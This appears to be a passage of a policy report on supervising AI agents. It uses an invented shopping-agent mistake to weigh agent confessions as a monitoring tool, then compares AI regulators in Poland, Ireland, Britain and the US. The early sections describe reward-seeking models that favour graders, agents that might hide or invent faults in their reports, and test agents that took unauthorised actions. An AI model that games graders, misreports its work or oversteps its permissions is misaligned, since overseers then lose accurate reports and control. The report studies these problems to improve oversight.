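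Suppose Cesta's agent makes 100,000 purchases, of which 2,000 are wrong. It confesses to 75% of the wrong ones and mistakenly confesses to 3% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong purchases | Correct purchases | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confesses | 1,500 | 2,940 | 34% |
| Agent doesn't confess | 500 | 95,060 | 0.5% |

With these invented figures, confessions would be a good way to choose which purchases to check, because a purchase with a confession is 17 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. They would be poor proof of a fault, since two in three confessions would be false alarms. The lack of a confession would be reassuring about a single purchase but not about the agent as a whole, which would still have hidden 500 mistakes.

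A separate reward also can't help a model confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised. If Cesta's agent thought Lena wanted a spare pram, it could honestly report that it had followed her instructions. The bank records and the log would still show two payments.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) raises a further doubt. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which used reinforcement learning without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one behavior and its users or developers preferred another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the grader's preference more often.

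The experiment used research versions and beliefs the researchers had planted, so it doesn't show how often a finished product would behave this way. But it matters for confessions, because a grader scores those too. A model that has learned to do what graders reward will confess honestly only if it expects the grader to reward honesty. It might hide a fault if the reader seems to want a clean report, or invent one if an inspector seems to want an admission.

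An inspectorate could adapt the experiment to test for this. It could give an agent the same purchase record several times, saying in some versions that the reader hopes to find no faults and in others that the reader is looking for them. Since the facts would be the same each time, an agent whose report changed would be responding to the reader. The inspectorate could also include purchases it knew to be wrong and count how many the agent admitted.

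If Cesta switched to another model whenever its agent confessed too often, developers would have a reason to train models that confess less. If an authority fined Cesta for every confession, Cesta would have a reason to turn the feature off. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding faults than for counting violations, and any penalty should be based on the log and other evidence.

AI could also help inspectorates read this material. The Mills Review recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority develop AI agents to supervise firms, partly because a change in a shared model can affect many firms at once without looking serious at any one of them. But if Cesta's agent, its monitoring software and the regulator's agent all ran on the same model, all three might accept the same bad reason for buying a second pram. An inspectorate would do better to use a model from another developer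 and have people check a sample of the purchases the model approved.

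## Which ways of dividing the work have been tried or proposed?

Lena's unwanted pram could have involved five kinds of authority in two countries, and governments disagree about how to organise such authorities. Poland has created a single AI commission, while Ireland has divided the work among 13 existing regulators and added a coordinator. Britain has a voluntary forum of regulators. It also has a testing institute, which a parliamentary committee wants to give a legal basis. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would place licensed private auditors under one public body. A good structure should avoid repeating work, get information to someone who can act on it, and keep reports reliable.

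### What governments have chosen so far

EU member states had to name their national AI authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that ten days before the deadline, 21 of the 27 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities. *Building a centralised national AI authority* (interface, 2026) reports that by early 2026, nine states had officially designated their authorities, ten had published proposals and eight had done neither.

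Of the 19 states with a design by then, 17 had split supervision among several bodies. Germany and Hungary each chose two, Spain seven, Sweden 11, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and France 14. The other two states chose a single body. Lithuania used its communications regulator, and Poland built a new institution. These counts are far below the 2,000 or so authorities that the law firm CMS found, partly because Pinto left out bodies that already supervise regulated products unless a national AI law named them.

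*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It counts 144 bodies that had some role in governing general-purpose AI at the end of July 2026. Governments had created only 31 of them for AI, and the researchers classed nine as dedicated AI regulators, five of which can't enforce anything.

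About half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but these are mostly older regulators. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have such powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. None of the national testing institutes does. The people who know most about AI therefore seldom work for bodies that can enforce rules.

Schwab and colleagues also found no body in the sample whose job is to combine reports from different companies. If the same fault appeared in three developers' models, each developer might report its own case, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

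The survey records formal rules, and people's behaviour can differ from them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force. A testing institute without formal powers could have similar influence in a country with that tradition, but assuming so elsewhere would be risky.

### A single authority in Poland

Poland's parliament passed its AI act on 3 July 2026. Most of it took effect on 11 August, with some rules on inspections and enforcement due to follow on 28 October, according to Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026). The new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence takes complaints, inspects companies and can fine them. It had to hold its first meeting by November. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported that the lower house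 elected Pamela Krzypkowska as the commission's chair on 18 September.

The government's main argument for a single authority was that Poland has few AI specialists, and separate regulators would compete to hire them. If 13 regulators each needed a team of specialists for three weeks a year, one shared team could do all the work in 39 weeks, provided the cases didn't arrive together. Thirteen separate teams would spend most of the year on other work. A single authority can also interpret the law consistently across industries and give the EU's AI Office a single point of contact.

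Critics of single authorities doubt that one body can understand hospitals, banks, schools and police forces equally well. interface cites Norway, which once assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers and lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency. The Polish commission tries to avoid this by giving seats to the competition, telecommunications, financial and broadcasting regulators, as Gazeta Prawna's *Ważna zmiana dla AI w Polsce. Jest podpis prezydenta* explains. But a seat for the financial regulator doesn't give the commission's own inspectors any experience of banking. The data protection authority has no seat, so in a case like Lena's the commission would have to contact it separately.

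Independence is a bigger worry. The digital ministry first proposed a separate agency with 100 staff and about €105 million over ten years. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the February 2026 draft provided 70 staff and about €65 million. Seventy is still a respectable number, since Spain's AI agency had about 30 staff in mid-2025. But the draft also put the staff inside the digital ministry, under its director general, and inspectors whose careers depend on a ministry may hesitate to criticise a project the ministry supports.

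The choice of chair added to this concern. In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other civil society groups called for a published list of candidates and a public hearing. The hearing took place, but Łozińska reports in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026) that on 11 September the only declared candidate was Krzypkowska, then a deputy director in the digital ministry. She had been responsible there for PLLuM, a Polish language model, so the commission may have to judge products built on her former project. Her experience could also help her recognise a poor technical answer.

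A less obvious risk is that companies could end up interpreting the law for themselves. A company can ask the commission how the law applies to its product. If the commission misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation stands, according to Infor.pl's *Prezydent podpisał ustawę o sztucznej inteligencji*. If companies sent 200 requests in a year and the staff could answer only 150 in time, the companies' own interpretations would stand for the other 50. The rule puts useful pressure on the commission to answer on time, but it makes understaffing dangerous.

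The commission's enforcement powers are also unclear. Gazeta Prawna lists withdrawing unlawful systems from the market among the commission's tasks, but Forsal.pl's *Nowe przepisy o sztucznej inteligencji podpisane* reports that parliament dropped its power to issue orders and bans. Both could be true if parliament removed only powers that went beyond EU law.

### Sector regulators with a coordinator in Ireland

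Ireland's bill, passed by its parliament, the Oireachtas, became law as the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Act No. 31 of 2026). Under the act, existing regulators supervise AI within their own fields. The act also makes a new AI Office of Ireland the country's contact point for the EU and provides for a national AI register and a forum where the regulators cooperate. The government announced the office's establishment on 30 July, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026).

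Supporters of this model want to keep the knowledge that sector regulators already have. Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) notes that the AI Office can support joint investigations and help these regulators obtain technical expertise. If the Office built a shared team of testers, Ireland could save much of the staff time that Poland hopes to save.

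Sector regulators also have influence over the companies they license. Schwab and colleagues found that financial supervisors in four jurisdictions had issued 15 of the survey's 55 recommendations backed by an enforcement body. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice can expect questions at the next inspection. But these supervisors usually rely on reporting rules written for other problems, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone.

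The main criticism is that the coordinator, the AI Office, is weak. An earlier outline of the law would have made it a market surveillance authority, but the published bill did not. Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) describes the office's resulting leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". It adds that the omission would put Ireland in breach of EU law, which requires a country's contact point to be a market surveillance authority. Matheson reported in the summer that the government intended to correct this through secondary legislation.

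The correction might satisfy EU law without making the office much stronger, because the office has no sector of its own to supervise. If all 13 regulators thought a faulty shopping agent was somebody else's responsibility, the office could raise the case at the forum but would have to persuade one of them to investigate. The earlier outline required the forum to meet at least quarterly, according to RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Quarterly meetings would be enough for regulators to compare suspicions about named companies, but an urgent warning would need a faster route.

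Poland and Ireland have made opposite trade-offs between power and independence. Poland's commission has strong powers but depends on a ministry for its staff. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the Irish office as an independent statutory body, but the regulators the office coordinates hold most of the powers.

### A forum of equals in Britain

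Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021. They share research, plan joint projects and try to give companies consistent advice. Each regulator keeps its own powers and makes its own decisions, and the forum has no common boss or enforcement powers.

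The best argument for the forum is that regulators with different aims can settle conflicts early without giving up those aims. For example, Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser promised more privacy but could also have strengthened Google's position in advertising. The competition regulator consulted the data protection regulator and in 2022 accepted legally binding commitments from Google that took both concerns into account. Google later abandoned the plan, so nobody could see how well the commitments would have worked. The two regulators might also have cooperated without the forum.

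In 2024 the forum began a pilot service for companies whose questions about AI or digital products fell within the remit of more than one member. A company such as Cesta could ask about payments and personal data together and receive one informal answer. This saves the company time and makes contradictory advice less likely. The service doesn't help an inspector who needs evidence about a particular failure.

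In 2021 a House of Lords committee that thought the forum too weak recommended giving it a statutory basis and a wider membership, but the government didn't adopt the plan. Membership is still voluntary, and a member that dislikes a joint project can assign its staff to other work. Membership also doesn't override the secrecy laws that bind each regulator.

Legal duties would make cooperation more dependable, but possibly more formal. Officials who now mention a half-formed suspicion to a colleague might wait for a lawyer to approve a letter. The forum also leaves out many authorities whose responsibilities could cover a deployed agent, including the medicines regulator and the police.

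### Licensed auditors and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would assign much of the inspection work to private auditors licensed by one public body, and it would pre-empt state laws. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a general case for licensed private regulators in 2023. In their proposal, a government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires companies to hire one. Private firms can pay technical staff more than governments can, and they have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. The government then supervises a few private regulators instead of every AI company.

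Companies that can choose among licensed private inspectors may prefer the least demanding one. The EU has licensed private bodies to certify medical devices since the 1990s. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and could hide the evidence. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants.

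The evidence from American accounting is more hopeful. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. Some countries refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls more often than those it couldn't. The countries also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work.

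This arrangement doesn't make audits reliable enough to trust unchecked. The board estimated that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Companies also still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to please them. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive.

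Federal pre-emption of state law would spare developers from separate state rules and audits, but if the federal body lost its budget or its will to enforce, no state could take over. Congress could avoid this by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed, or by restoring state powers if the federal body failed to inspect a developer within a set time. Developers would object that the first option would bring back differing state rules. The second would give them a single set of rules as long as the federal body inspected on time.

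### Giving Britain's testing institute a legal basis

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the AI Security Institute to have a statutory footing. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had already said that the government would make developers' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. No such law has followed, and in July 2026 Schwab and colleagues recorded that the institute had no statutory mandate.

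A law could protect the institute from sudden closure and give it a right to test models. That right would matter because developers can otherwise choose not to submit a model, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A testing institute can also serve many authorities. Ofcom, the financial regulator and a hospital inspectorate could all use the same test of whether a model leaks private information, then apply their own rules to the result.

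Keeping the tester separate from the enforcer may encourage developers to be candid, as it does when American pilots report to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The comparison is weaker if the institute must pass every finding to someone who can impose a fine. A developer that expected this might answer only the questions it had to, and a compulsory test can reveal less than a voluntary one if the developer is unhelpful.

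A British law could also achieve only so much because the largest American developers keep their models and most of their senior staff outside Britain. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then release it there late or not at all. The developer would have even more reason to do so if the White House had asked it to withhold the model from foreign testers.

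Putting the institute on a statutory footing wouldn't by itself create a duty for anyone to enforce against developers. Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on a model's provider. If the institute proved that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator might still have no legal basis for ordering the developer to correct it. As well as giving the institute a right to test, Parliament would need to create a duty for developers and choose an authority to enforce it.

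Until then, the British institute could share some findings with the EU's AI Office, which can order changes to a model sold in Europe. The AI Office already works with testers such as METR, which has a contract to help with its methods for assessing loss of control. But if the institute shared test results without developers' consent, developers could withdraw the access they voluntarily give it.

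The institute needs an inspector too. In July 2026 it reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its own tests. Schwab and colleagues cite 19 such events in ten test runs. Publishing the report was a good sign, but a law that gave the institute more power should also require it to report its own incidents to someone else.

### Why merging agencies rarely removes overlap

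One option is to merge agencies with overlapping powers, as President Obama proposed in 2012 when he asked Congress for the power to combine US federal agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that mergers won't solve the problems of divided authority, because lawmakers keep creating overlapping powers, often for political reasons that remain after a reorganisation. Many problems also concern several agencies however responsibilities are divided.

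Poland's example supports their argument. It chose the most centralised structure in the EU, yet its commission must still cooperate with the patent office, the medicines regulator and cybersecurity bodies, and the EU's AI Office still supervises the models. The merger brought only some disagreements inside one organisation. Similarly, after Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, more than 80 congressional committees and subcommittees kept some authority over it.

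Freeman and Rossi prefer to coordinate agencies while keeping the benefits of having several, such as competition and mutual scrutiny. One of their tools is a duty to consult, which can be weak or strong. The table applies their categories to an invented case, in which a testing institute tells a regulator that a model's safeguards have failed.

| Type of consultation | What the regulator would have to do |
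|---|---|
| Discretionary | Nothing, though it may ask the institute for advice |
| Mandatory | Ask the institute before deciding, but it may ignore the answer |
| Public response | Publish its reasons if it rejects the institute's advice |
| Default position | Accept the institute's finding unless it can justify departing from it |
| Concurrence | Obtain the institute's agreement before acting |

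The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order an airline or a regulator to do anything, but the transportation secretary must publicly answer its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Britain could adopt this rule for its AI institute without giving the institute enforcement powers. A default position would be stronger and would suit dangers that the regulator lacks the expertise to judge.

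Requiring both bodies to agree works better for approving a model than for halting one, because dangerous models would get through more often if either body could block a halt.

Agencies can also sign agreements on who does what. These are quick to write and easy to change, but a badly written one can block a warning. Before the bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits. An agreement between the regulators required the FDIC to show that a bank posed a heightened risk before examining it, but the FDIC needed better access to the bank to show this, and the main supervisor resisted. Official investigators criticised the agreement in 2010, and the regulators rewrote it. An agreement between AI inspectorates should therefore let a second inspectorate inspect on reasonable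 suspicion.

Agencies can go further and write joint rules. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates greenhouse gases, and the highway safety agency, which regulates fuel economy, issued matching standards for new cars, so carmakers could design one fleet to satisfy both. An AI authority and a data protection authority could similarly write one rule on what an agent's log must contain and when the company must delete it.

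The last tool is central supervision. A president can order agencies to cooperate, settle their disputes and review their draft rules. This can break a deadlock quickly, but the same power can be used to keep agencies from sharing information, as when administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports.

Freeman worked in the White House on some of the policies the article describes, which may partly explain the article's confidence in presidential leadership. The approach also requires someone with authority over the agencies. A president can coordinate federal bodies but has no such authority over California's officials or the British institute. Coordinating with them would require agreements, or a legislature with power over both sides.

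### How exclusive remits let companies choose a weak supervisor

American banking suggests that companies can play supervisors off against each other more easily when each supervisor has an exclusive remit, although critics often raise this problem as an objection to overlapping agencies. Under the rules before 2010, a bank could change its main federal supervisor by changing its type of licence. The old supervisor then lost that role and any fees the bank had been paying it.

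In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the supervisor of national banks to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many considered more lenient. The office depended on fees from the banks it supervised, so it had a reason to attract and keep them. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Bank of America bought it. Countrywide had been making risky loans before it switched, so the new supervisor didn't cause all of its problems. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

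Suppose three supervisors would catch 70%, 60% and 30% of a bank's serious failings. If the bank can choose which one of them supervises it, a bank with something to hide will choose the one that catches 30%. If all three keep their authority and their misses are independent, together they catch about 92%. Even if the weaker two find only what the strictest would have found, together they catch 70%. The drawbacks are that the bank may face up to three inspections and that supervisors may shirk.

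Better evidence comes from American banks with state licences, which federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. In 2014 the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that the same banks received from each. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The fixed schedule prevented banks from choosing to see only the more lenient supervisor. The rotation also revealed the difference in standards, which would have been hard to detect if each supervisor had examined a separate group of banks.

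Letting banks choose their supervisor isn't always harmful. A bank may switch because another supervisor understands its business better. The economist Richard Rosen found in 2003 that banks that switched generally earned more without becoming more likely to fail, but his study covers the years before the financial crisis, when weak supervision may have looked harmless.

For AI, the risk that companies will seek out a lenient inspectorate depends on whether choosing one shuts out the others. A company that sells an agent across the EU gains little by moving to a country with a lenient authority, because authorities in the other countries where it sells can still act. It has more to gain if a change of ownership gives it a new supervisor with sole authority over it. The risk is greatest with licensed auditors, because a developer that may hire any of them can choose the most lenient. Pre-emption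 would add to that risk by removing the state officials who might notice such a choice.

### Comparing the five structures

None of the five approaches has been used to supervise frontier AI for long enough to show whether it works, so the table draws on evidence from other fields where it exists. Entries marked "evidence" rest on observed cases or studies, and those marked "reasoning" are inferred from how the structure should work.

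| Structure | How much work is repeated? | Does information reach those who can act? | Do reports stay reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority (Poland) | Little, because one team can serve every sector (reasoning) | Quickly within the commission, but data protection and the AI Office remain outside (reasoning) | Generalists can miss problems that specialists would see (evidence from Norway); dependence on a ministry may soften findings (reasoning) |
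| Sector regulators with a coordinator (Ireland) | Some, unless the coordinator provides shared testers (reasoning) | Only if the coordinator can persuade a regulator to take the case (reasoning) | Specialists can judge a company's answers better (evidence from Norway) |
| Voluntary forum (UK) | Less conflicting advice (limited evidence from the Google case), but separate investigations continue (reasoning) | As far as each member's law and willingness allow (reasoning) | Members keep independent views, but nobody checks their reports (reasoning) |
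| Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Little, if one audit replaces several state audits (reasoning) | Only if the public body receives full reports and has power to act (reasoning) | Poorly when companies choose and pay auditors (evidence from Gujarat); better when a public body inspects the auditors (evidence from accounting) |
| Testing institute (UK proposal) | Little, because several regulators can use one test (reasoning) | Not dependably, since testing institutes lack enforcement powers (evidence from the 20-jurisdiction survey) | Candour may improve when the tester can't punish (evidence from aviation), but developers can refuse voluntary tests (evidence from Britain) |
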